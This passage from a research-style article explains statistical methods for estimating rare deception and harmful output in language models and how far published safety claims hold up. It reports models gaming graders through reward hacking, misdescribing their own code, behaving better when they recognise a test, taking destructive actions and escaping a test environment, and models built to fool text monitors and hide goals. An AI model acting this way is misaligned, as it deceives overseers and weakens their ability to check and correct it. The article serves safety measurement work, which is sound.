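calculated here over the sampled lies. With 500 equal weights it is 500. With 500 fabrications and one omission it falls to about 2, a clear warning that a single example dominates the estimate. But when the sample contains no omissions, the effective sample size is also 500. A low value is therefore a reason to distrust an estimate, but a high value can't rule out an entire kind of lie that the biased version almost never tells.

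Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If a share $r$ of $N$ biased samples shows the behavior, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two versions distribute probability among the lies. It is zero when all lies have equal weights. Both biased versions in the example lie about half the time, so the first term in the brackets is about 1 for each. The second term is zero for the first version and about 399 for the other, which raises the relative error from 3% to 63%. Making lies common is therefore only part of the task, because the mix of lies must also stay close to the original.

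### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark using small models with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs of eight types, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next, which happened for between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 inputs. They obtained reference values from 4.3 billion random inputs, but gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

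Two of the methods used importance sampling. One used gradients to find which input tokens favored the target token, and sampled those tokens more often. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favored inputs with a high score for the target token. The first method did better on the smaller models, but the second did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens mattered more in those models.

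The other two methods extrapolated from activations and didn't need to find any input that triggered the event. One recorded activation vectors from ordinary inputs and split each into a part along a direction favoring the target token and a remainder. It then combined every first part with every remainder to turn $n$ real vectors into $n^2$ artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target. This works if the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. The other, simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

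Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombining activations. The bell curve method was barely better than Wu and Hilton's stand-in for plain sampling, which gives the same best guess for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods based on activations because they want to detect models that behave well until an input contains a clue that they are no longer being tested. If a search cannot find such an input, importance sampling will give an estimate of zero. A method based on activations could in principle still give a positive estimate, but the experiments did not include a hidden trigger of this kind.

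### Steering, rewriting and retraining

For rare outputs, Angell and colleagues made the biased version by steering the model's activations toward harmful answers. They mixed the steered model's word probabilities with the original's, and could switch back to the original model partway through an answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of each change. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples from the original model. Across all their experiments, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

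The agreement is difficult to verify for the rarest answers. The researchers left out requests for which plain sampling found nothing harmful. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 plain samples will include no harmful answers about 90% of the time, and will otherwise overestimate the probability at least tenfold. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about probabilities well below 1 in 10,000.

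The method also worked on leading questions that invited sycophantic or invented answers, and it saved the most samples on sycophancy, which was rarer. In another test, rewording a harmful request often changed its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The higher figure was the largest estimate among 25 rewordings, so chance may have exaggerated the increase, and plain sampling could not confirm the lower figure. Still, a rate measured on one wording does not reliably predict the rate on others.

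Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, left the model unchanged. They started with a 100-token story by TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. At each step, their sampler cut the story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result so as to favor stories that were hard to read. They repeated this with increasingly strong preferences for such stories, then reweighted and combined the samples. The method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than those visible in about 4 million plain samples, using a similar number of generated tokens. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full size, so these are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

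Many of the extreme stories were not sophisticated prose. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the readability formula treated as a very long word. A search for the highest scores on a deception probe could similarly return strange text rather than deception.

Yang and colleagues instead retrained the model to make the event more likely. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, penalizes departures from the original word probabilities and strengthens or relaxes the penalty according to the effective sample size. They tested it on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, such as a rare word, three particular words in one answer, or a high score from a profanity classifier.

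For the word events, the researchers could calculate precise reference values from the model's next-word probabilities, without waiting for the word to appear. For 50-token answers and event probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Retraining used another 38,400 samples per event, but the method still took about 950 times less computing time.

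The gains were smaller for more complex events. When three words had to appear in any order, computing time fell by at most a factor of about eleven, and for the more common combinations the retraining took more computing time than it saved. In a comparison on five word-based events, Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of the three rarest, although its standard convergence check had not detected a problem. That comparison did not tune the schedule for each event, so it may underestimate their method.

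Retraining needs a smooth score that indicates progress toward the event. Such a score is easy to define when the event is the appearance of a word, but there is no equivalent formula for lying. A deception probe could provide the score, and it wouldn't have to be precise. If the probe also gives fiction high scores, the team wastes some samples on stories that it later counts as honest. But if the probe gives omissions low scores, retraining may make them even rarer in the biased version, and the estimate may miss them.

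### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of moderately rare ones. Suppose a score rises as an answer gets closer to the behavior:

1. Draw 1,000 answers from the model and find the score that the top 100 exceed. This is the first level.
2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Vary each copy at random in a way that preserves the model's own probabilities, and reject any change that takes it back below the level.
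4. Find the score that the top 100 of the new set exceed, and repeat until the level reaches the behavior itself.
5. Multiply the shares that passed each level.

If a tenth of the samples pass each of six levels, the estimated rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With 1,000 samples per level, each level adds 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009, to the squared relative error. The total is 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23% from 6,000 samples. Plain sampling would need roughly 18 million samples for the same precision.

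This calculation assumes independent samples at every level. In practice, the copies resemble one another unless the team varies them for a long time, and this resemblance increases the error. The score also has to rise along every important route to the behavior. If some lies come from answers that look ordinary until the last sentence, the first few levels will probably discard those answers.

Splitting relies on small random changes, which are easy to make to numbers but hard to make to text. Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore applied it to activation vectors in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They measured each vector by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than a normal curve to activations from ordinary inputs, then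 moved vectors through it toward the target.

Whether this was the best method depended on how the researchers scored mistakes. Wu and Hilton had used the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, but one ten times too high costs only 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinity, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true values, which a team in practice wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

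When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better than recombining activations on the one- and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining activations did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety team may prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low, but this ranking does not mean that recombining activations locates rare events more accurately.

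Splitting may find some vectors that don't correspond to any text, in which case it would count events that can't happen. The reference values are also noisy. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Tail extrapolation uses the most extreme results from a small test to predict what a larger one would contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behavior. They convert it to a score,

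$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the expected probability for the worst prompt in a larger set.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt has an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ and the tenth-worst has $10^{-6}$. On a straight line through these points, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%. If the worst prompt in the test had instead had a probability of $10^{-3.5}$, the forecast would be 6.4%. Fitting the line to all ten of the worst prompts reduces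 this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk more often.

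They also tested whether different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers to multiple-choice questions that involved power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the small test made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage is modest, and a model may act differently as an agent than when it chooses between two written options.

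The extrapolation assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't account for a trigger that works differently. If the sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024 were tested only on prompts dated 2023, the highest scores would reflect ordinary variation and couldn't be used to predict its behavior on prompts dated 2024.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and used 30% to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, so the test doesn't show how well the forecast would work for new requests.

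### How close the tests came to real misbehavior

| Study | What varied | Event | Rarest rate with a reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | One token ranks first | 1 in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | One token ranks first | 1 in a billion |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | Chosen words appear | 1 in a billion |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | High profanity score | 1 in 16,000 |
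| Dorman and colleagues | Outputs | Extreme readability or probability of a story | About 1 in a million |
| Jones and colleagues | Inputs | Harmful answer or misaligned choice | About 1 prompt in 100,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | Harmful, sycophantic or invented answer | 1 in 10,000 |

The evidence for extremely low rates comes from events that a computer can check exactly. Angell and colleagues studied full answers, and Jones and colleagues studied choices of action. Both are closer to agent behavior, but the reference values in those experiments don't go nearly as low. None of the studies estimated how often an agent lies while using tools. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to conversations, which would multiply the weights across all of the model's turns and require a second model to play the user. Longer conversations would probably make the weights more unequal.

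### Using the biased samples to test a probe

A model steered to lie half the time could also supply the examples that deception probes lack. The team could save the text of each lie, append it to the original prompt, and record the original model's activations as it processes that text. These are the same activations the original model would have had if it had written the lie itself. The steered model's activations would be misleading, because steering adds a fixed vector that a probe could detect instead of the lie.

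The same applies if the team produces lies with an instruction. It can remove the instruction before recording the activations, and calculate the weights from the original model's probabilities without it. If nearly all the weight falls on a few answers, the model would hardly ever tell most of these lies without the instruction, so they are poor substitutes for spontaneous ones.

The remaining difference is how often each kind of lie appears. Suppose a biased version fabricates 10% of the time and omits 40% of the time, while the original model's lies are 80% fabrications and 20% omissions. In 1,000 samples, a probe catches 90 of 100 fabrications and 120 of 400 omissions. Its unweighted recall is 42%. Its weighted recall is

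$$\frac{\sum_{\text{caught}} w}{\sum_{\text{all lies}} w} = 78\%$$

which is what the probe would achieve on the original model's own lies. The effective sample size is 154, so the 500 lies give about as much information about recall as 154 unbiased ones.

Weights matter less for training. If the team wants a probe that recognizes omissions, it may do better to weight all 400 equally than to reduce them to a fifth of the total weight. Honest test answers can come straight from the original model, which produces plenty of them.

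The way the team found the lies can still make the probe look more accurate than it is. If the team steered the model along the probe's direction, it probably collected mostly lies that the probe recognizes. Weighting can't compensate for lies that never appeared in the sample. It is safer to produce the lies with an unrelated method, such as a prompt or a direction learned from different data.

### When the detector makes mistakes

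All these methods need someone or something to decide which answers are lies. With recall $R$, false-positive rate $F$ and prevalence $\pi$, a detector flags a share $g = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$ of answers. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{g - F}{R - F}$$

that is, the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the recall minus the false-positive rate. With a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a flag rate of 1.79%, the corrected rate is 0.0079/0.79, or 1%. Without the correction, the team would report nearly twice that.

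The correction breaks down when lies are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the team believes that the false-positive rate is 1%:

| Actual false-positive rate | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.008% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.1% | 1.108% | 14 in 10,000 |
| 0.9% | 0.908% | −12 in 10,000 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate makes the estimate either 14 times too high or negative, which is impossible, depending on the error's direction. To keep this source of error to 10% of the true rate, the team would need about 160 million labelled honest answers. Even if the team knew the false-positive rate exactly, an estimate based on flags from 100,000 monitored answers would have a standard error four times the true rate.

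A weak detector magnifies any error in the flag rate. If it catches 2% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers, the formula divides by the difference, 0.01, which multiplies the error by 100. The formula also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in use as in testing, which is often untrue of deception probes.

Importance sampling doesn't avoid this problem. In the first example, the biased version answers honestly half the time and the original model almost always does, so an average honest answer has a weight of about 2. If the detector wrongly flags one such answer in 1,000 samples, that mistake adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true rate of lying.

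Judge errors could also have inflated the share of requests for which Angell and colleagues found a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if no answers were harmful. But the judge flagged an answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 2 in 100,000 if the errors were spread evenly. At the same rate, errors would account for at most about 18% of requests to Llama, far less than the 74% observed.

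A team using importance sampling can review the flagged answers by hand, starting with those that have the largest weights. In the first example, the team would check about 500 answers instead of labelling 160 million. If the reviewers can recognize a lie, their review removes the false alarms. The team can then divide the remaining total by the detector's weighted recall to account for missed lies. Even if the true recall is 60% and the team assumes 80%, its estimate is only 25% too low.

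## How well do published safety claims pass these checks?

Developers already use model internals to assess new models, and some publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. A team can use such a result to choose which transcripts to examine more closely, or run a probe as a monitor that sends suspicious cases to reviewers. It can also cite the absence of a signal as evidence that the model doesn't deceive, but that claim requires much stronger support.

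### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 recognized tests and acted on this in 43% of its automated audit transcripts. The figures for three other Claude models were 36%, 35% and 32%. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the 43% figure in detail.

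The statistical significance of the increase depends on the number of transcripts. If 43% and 36% each came from 100 independent transcripts, the gap would be about one standard error. With 1,000 each, it would be more than three standard errors.

More transcripts would not help if the tools work better on one model than on another. Suppose two models each recognize and act on a test in half of their transcripts, and the tools raise no false alarms. If the tools detect 72% of these cases in one model and 86% in the other, the measured rates will be 36% and 43%.

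Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had significant awareness of being tested or graded and did not always put it into words. According to a summary of the model's card by Digital Applied (2026), the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where it had good opportunities to exploit the grader. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself. Such cases are hard to verify because the awareness doesn't appear in the transcript. Researchers can test the tools by telling the model in the prompt whether it is being tested, but tools that work in those cases may still miss a suspicion the model formed on its own.

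Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. But the internals may reflect only the type of action, rather than whether it is transgressive in context. For example, deleting someone's files may activate a "wrongdoing" feature even if the owner requested the deletion. Comparing the same action with and without permission would help distinguish these explanations.

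Features for such concepts can also help investigators decide what to read. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features have labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and Anthropic used gradients to identify the causally important ones. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated pipeline that regularly sampled transcripts from later in the model's training and used such features to flag some of them. If some labels are wrong, investigators lose time on harmless transcripts, but they can still judge each one by reading it.

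### Does that awareness change what the model does?

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a concept a model represents and one it relies on. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without using it in its decision. The audit score for Mythos 5.2 also covers reliance, since a score of 6 or more means that awareness shaped a choice.

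Resampling can't show whether awareness of a test makes a model cheat less. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of the transcripts where its awareness appears high and in 30% of the others. Awareness may reduce cheating, or the environments that look most artificial may offer fewer chances to cheat. With a large dataset, the gap would appear in nearly every resample under either explanation. If researchers suppress the model's internal signal of awareness in the high-awareness environments and change nothing else, cheating should rise toward 30% under the first explanation and stay near 10% under the second. They would also need random directions as a control, as in Luikham's steering experiment.

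According to cheema, the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behavior. The missing estimate doesn't count as a failed check, and the model may behave the same way with or without that awareness.

Researchers can also intervene on the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It is good evidence that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change its behavior, but it doesn't show that the model suspected a test without the line, or which internal signal produced the effect. Researchers could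 next keep the line, suppress a candidate internal signal and see whether the cheating returns.

### Monitoring reward hacking

This kind of cheating is often called reward hacking: earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by writing code that passes only the visible tests. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor for it. The researchers trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights) for a language model, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They trained SAEs on the activations, then classifiers that combine the signals from each token into one prediction per answer. They used separate data for the SAEs, the classifiers and the final test.

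Testing the classifier on separate data prevents it from succeeding by memorizing examples. But the two adapters were trained on different kinds of text, so the classifier could still do well by detecting which adapter was active. Testing it on adapters that were not used to train it is a harder check, especially if those adapters were trained on a mixture of both kinds of text.

Monitoring a model's internals is most useful when its output doesn't reveal a reward hack. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, which describes a small experiment, points out that the hacks that emerge in training are often lazy and obvious, so a simple check of the output can find them. Subtle hacks almost never appeared, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a probe would catch them.

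Interventions also provide evidence. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models along directions found in three ways, including a difference of means and a gradient-based method. Steering significantly reduced reward hacking with a much smaller loss in the models' abilities, and directions from coding tasks also worked in other domains. This supports the claim that the directions affect hacking in more than one setting, but it doesn't show what share of hacks a monitor based on them would catch.

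### When training changes the signal

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied what happens when developers train a model to avoid behavior that a probe detects. They cite a 2026 study by Bergen and colleagues, *Monitoring and discovering reward hacking with internal representations during LLM evaluations*, as evidence that models represent reward hacking clearly enough for a probe to find it.

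To penalize hacking, developers can use the probe's score only as a penalty on what the model writes, so that the model learns to write answers with lower scores. Or they can let training also adjust the activations behind the score, but then the model could write the same hack and get a lower score. The second method substantially damaged the original probe, even when hacking fell, though a linear probe refitted to the trained model worked again. With the first method, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

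In a similar experiment on sycophancy, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted probe had a perfect AUROC. But refitting needs labelled examples, and a model that has mostly stopped hacking produces few new hacks to label. A team could replay old hacks through the new model, but any hacks that survived training may be of a different kind.

Even a refitted linear probe can miss a concept that a network still encodes. Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction that carried an unwanted concept from a small artificial network while training it on a task for which the concept was useful. When they removed the direction at least every ten steps, a linear probe found almost nothing (R² of at most 0.014), but a small neural network still recovered the concept with an R² of 0.99.

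The network had stored the concept in combination with other information. For a simplified version, let the concept be $x$, which is 1 or −1, and let $c$ be an unrelated property that is equally often 1 or −1. If the network stores the product $xc$, that value is 1 half the time whatever $x$ is, so a linear probe learns nothing from it. A later layer that also has $c$ can recover the concept:

$$xc \times c = x$$

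This experiment used one seed and a very small network, so it shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common in large models. In most of the larger experiments, a refitted linear probe was enough.

### What it means when a monitor finds nothing

Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-horizon strategic deception. This claim is about monitoring in general, not a particular probe, but the same reasoning applies.

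Suppose a monitor with recall $R$ checks $n$ independent answers and finds no deception. If a share $\pi$ of answers is deceptive, the chance of catching deception in any one answer is $\pi R$. The rule of three then gives

$$\pi \le \frac{3}{nR}$$

with 95% confidence. After a million answers, the limit depends on the recall:

| Recall on the relevant kind of deception | Highest plausible rate |
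|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in a million |
| 75% | 4 in a million |
| 10% | 30 in a million |
| 2% | 150 in a million |
| Unknown | No limit |

Recall has to be measured on the kind of deception the safety claim is about. The probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught at least 95% of the lies in their original tests, but that figure can't be used for lies told for other reasons. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often goes along with prompts that ask it to assert falsehoods. Examples of those falsehoods should be easier to collect, but a monitor's recall on them wouldn't show its recall on long-term plans to deceive.

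The evaluation group METR had no ground truth for checking whether its own monitors worked, so it created the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which provides labelled transcripts of reward hacking, sandbagging and harmless runs. Labelling is difficult even with the full transcript. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected a bug, then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed what its code did.

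Finding nothing also means little if the model had no reason or opportunity to misbehave. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, similarly warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the researchers planted.

A probe can therefore be useful for finding cases to investigate even if the absence of a flag is poor evidence of honesty. Suppose a model denies having a hidden goal, and there is a 10% chance that it has one. Suppose also that a probe flags 40% of false denials and 2% of honest ones, as the axial probe trained on FIBS did in the median test. A flag multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 0.40/0.02, or 20, which raises the probability from 10% to 69%. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.98, which lowers the probability only to 6.4%. Asking the same question ten times would help only if the probe's misses were independent.

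### What more access and more labels buy

Outside auditors may not be able to run a probe, because developers are reluctant to share activations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes a recent investigation with very limited access. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact their report.

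The study tested how much access to a model helps lie detection by training detectors for four language models, varying the detectors' access, data and computing power. Detectors given only the text of the reply had AUROCs from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output to a detector that already had the text and word probabilities raised the AUROC by an average of 0.13. Each further layer usually added 0.01 or less, although the detector for Mistral kept improving.

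More labeled transcripts helped most when the detector had no hidden layers. Going from 100 to 3,000 raised that detector's AUROC by about 0.17, to 0.90. A detector with one hidden layer reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. With 3,000 transcripts, making the detector 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

These figures may overstate how much activations reveal about lying. The detectors weren't given the system prompt that told the model to lie, but traces of it in the hidden layer may have helped them. An auditor who can already read the system prompt might gain less from the activations.

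The results on new types of lie support the same conclusion. When the model picked a different answer under harm pressure, detectors did best with word probabilities and slightly worse with hidden layers. Adding more instructed lies also made the probes slightly worse on other types. An auditor who already has several hundred instructed lies would therefore probably gain more from a few dozen lies of another kind than from thousands more instructed ones.

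The study handles randomness unusually well. For each combination of resources, it uses eight draws of the data with eight probe seeds each, and it reports intervals across the draws. But its maps of how one resource can replace another show only the run that scored best on the test set out of those 64. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would typically be more than two standard deviations above the average. An auditor couldn't choose a run this way in practice, and so should expect worse performance than the maps show.

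Access matters even more when the developer may not answer honestly. In another experiment, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised the AUROC.

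### The claims compared

In the table, "not reported" means that a result is missing, which counts neither for nor against a claim.

| Claim | Source of the signal | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 recognized a test and acted on this in 43% of audit transcripts | Interpretability tools and a judge model | Telling the related Fable 5.2 about a test changed its behavior in one environment | Effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior largely not reported, according to cheema | Lead |
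| Probes can still detect reward hacking after training against it (Fel and colleagues) | Linear probe on activations | Refitted probes worked | The original probe degraded when training could adjust its score | Monitor, with regular refitting |
| Certain directions affect reward hacking (Meek and colleagues) | Three ways of finding a direction | Steering reduced hacking, including in new domains | Steering doesn't measure a monitor's recall | Reducing hacking, choosing signals to monitor |
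| Activations improve lie detection (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*) | Small neural networks on activations | Held-out statements, redrawn data and new seeds | AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new types of lie | Monitor for instructed lies, lead for others |
| Monitoring found no long-term strategic deception by Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Monitoring of the model's use | No cases found | The limit on the rate depends on recall for such deception | Limit on the rate, if recall is known |

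An overlap score like the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for circuits would not settle any of these claims. The reward-hacking and lie-detection probes failed when training or the situation changed, and high overlap between probes refitted on the original data could not have predicted those failures.

### The case for using imperfect evidence

Developers can't wait for a perfect detector, because the alternatives have gaps too. Anthropic describes its interpretability methods for Claude Opus 4.6 as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior, and that use doesn't require every signal to be right.

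*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at FAR.AI, makes a broader case for white-box tools. The usual alternative is to have another model read the transcripts, and the team built models that defeat such monitoring. One judged transcripts accurately, except that it always approved its own answers when they helped with biological weapons. Another wrote code that worked only for the given test case and persuaded a weaker monitor to accept it. A third always used the word "incidentally" in physics answers and convincingly denied having that goal.

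A linear probe has no goals and can't collude with the model it monitors. The team also argues that strategic deception probably requires a consistent internal representation of the truth, which a probe could read. But these examples show only that a text monitor can fail, not that a probe would have caught the same models. The team acknowledges that probes may generalize worse than monitors built on large language models.

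The team expects ordinary reinforcement learning to put less pressure on internal representations than on outputs, so models should be less likely to learn to evade probes than to evade text monitors. Fel and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this, since their original probe stayed largely reliable when training couldn't adjust its score directly. They caution that longer training can still degrade a probe, and that it is unclear whether their favorable results will hold for frontier models.

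The value of adding a probe depends on which lies it catches that other methods miss. Suppose a text monitor catches 70% of lies and a probe catches 40%. Together they catch 82% if their misses are independent, but still 70% if the probe catches only lies that the monitor already finds. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe would also flag 20,000 of every million honest answers. Developers could make a probe's value easier to judge by publishing how many confirmed lies only the probe caught, and how many false alarms reviewers had to read to find them.
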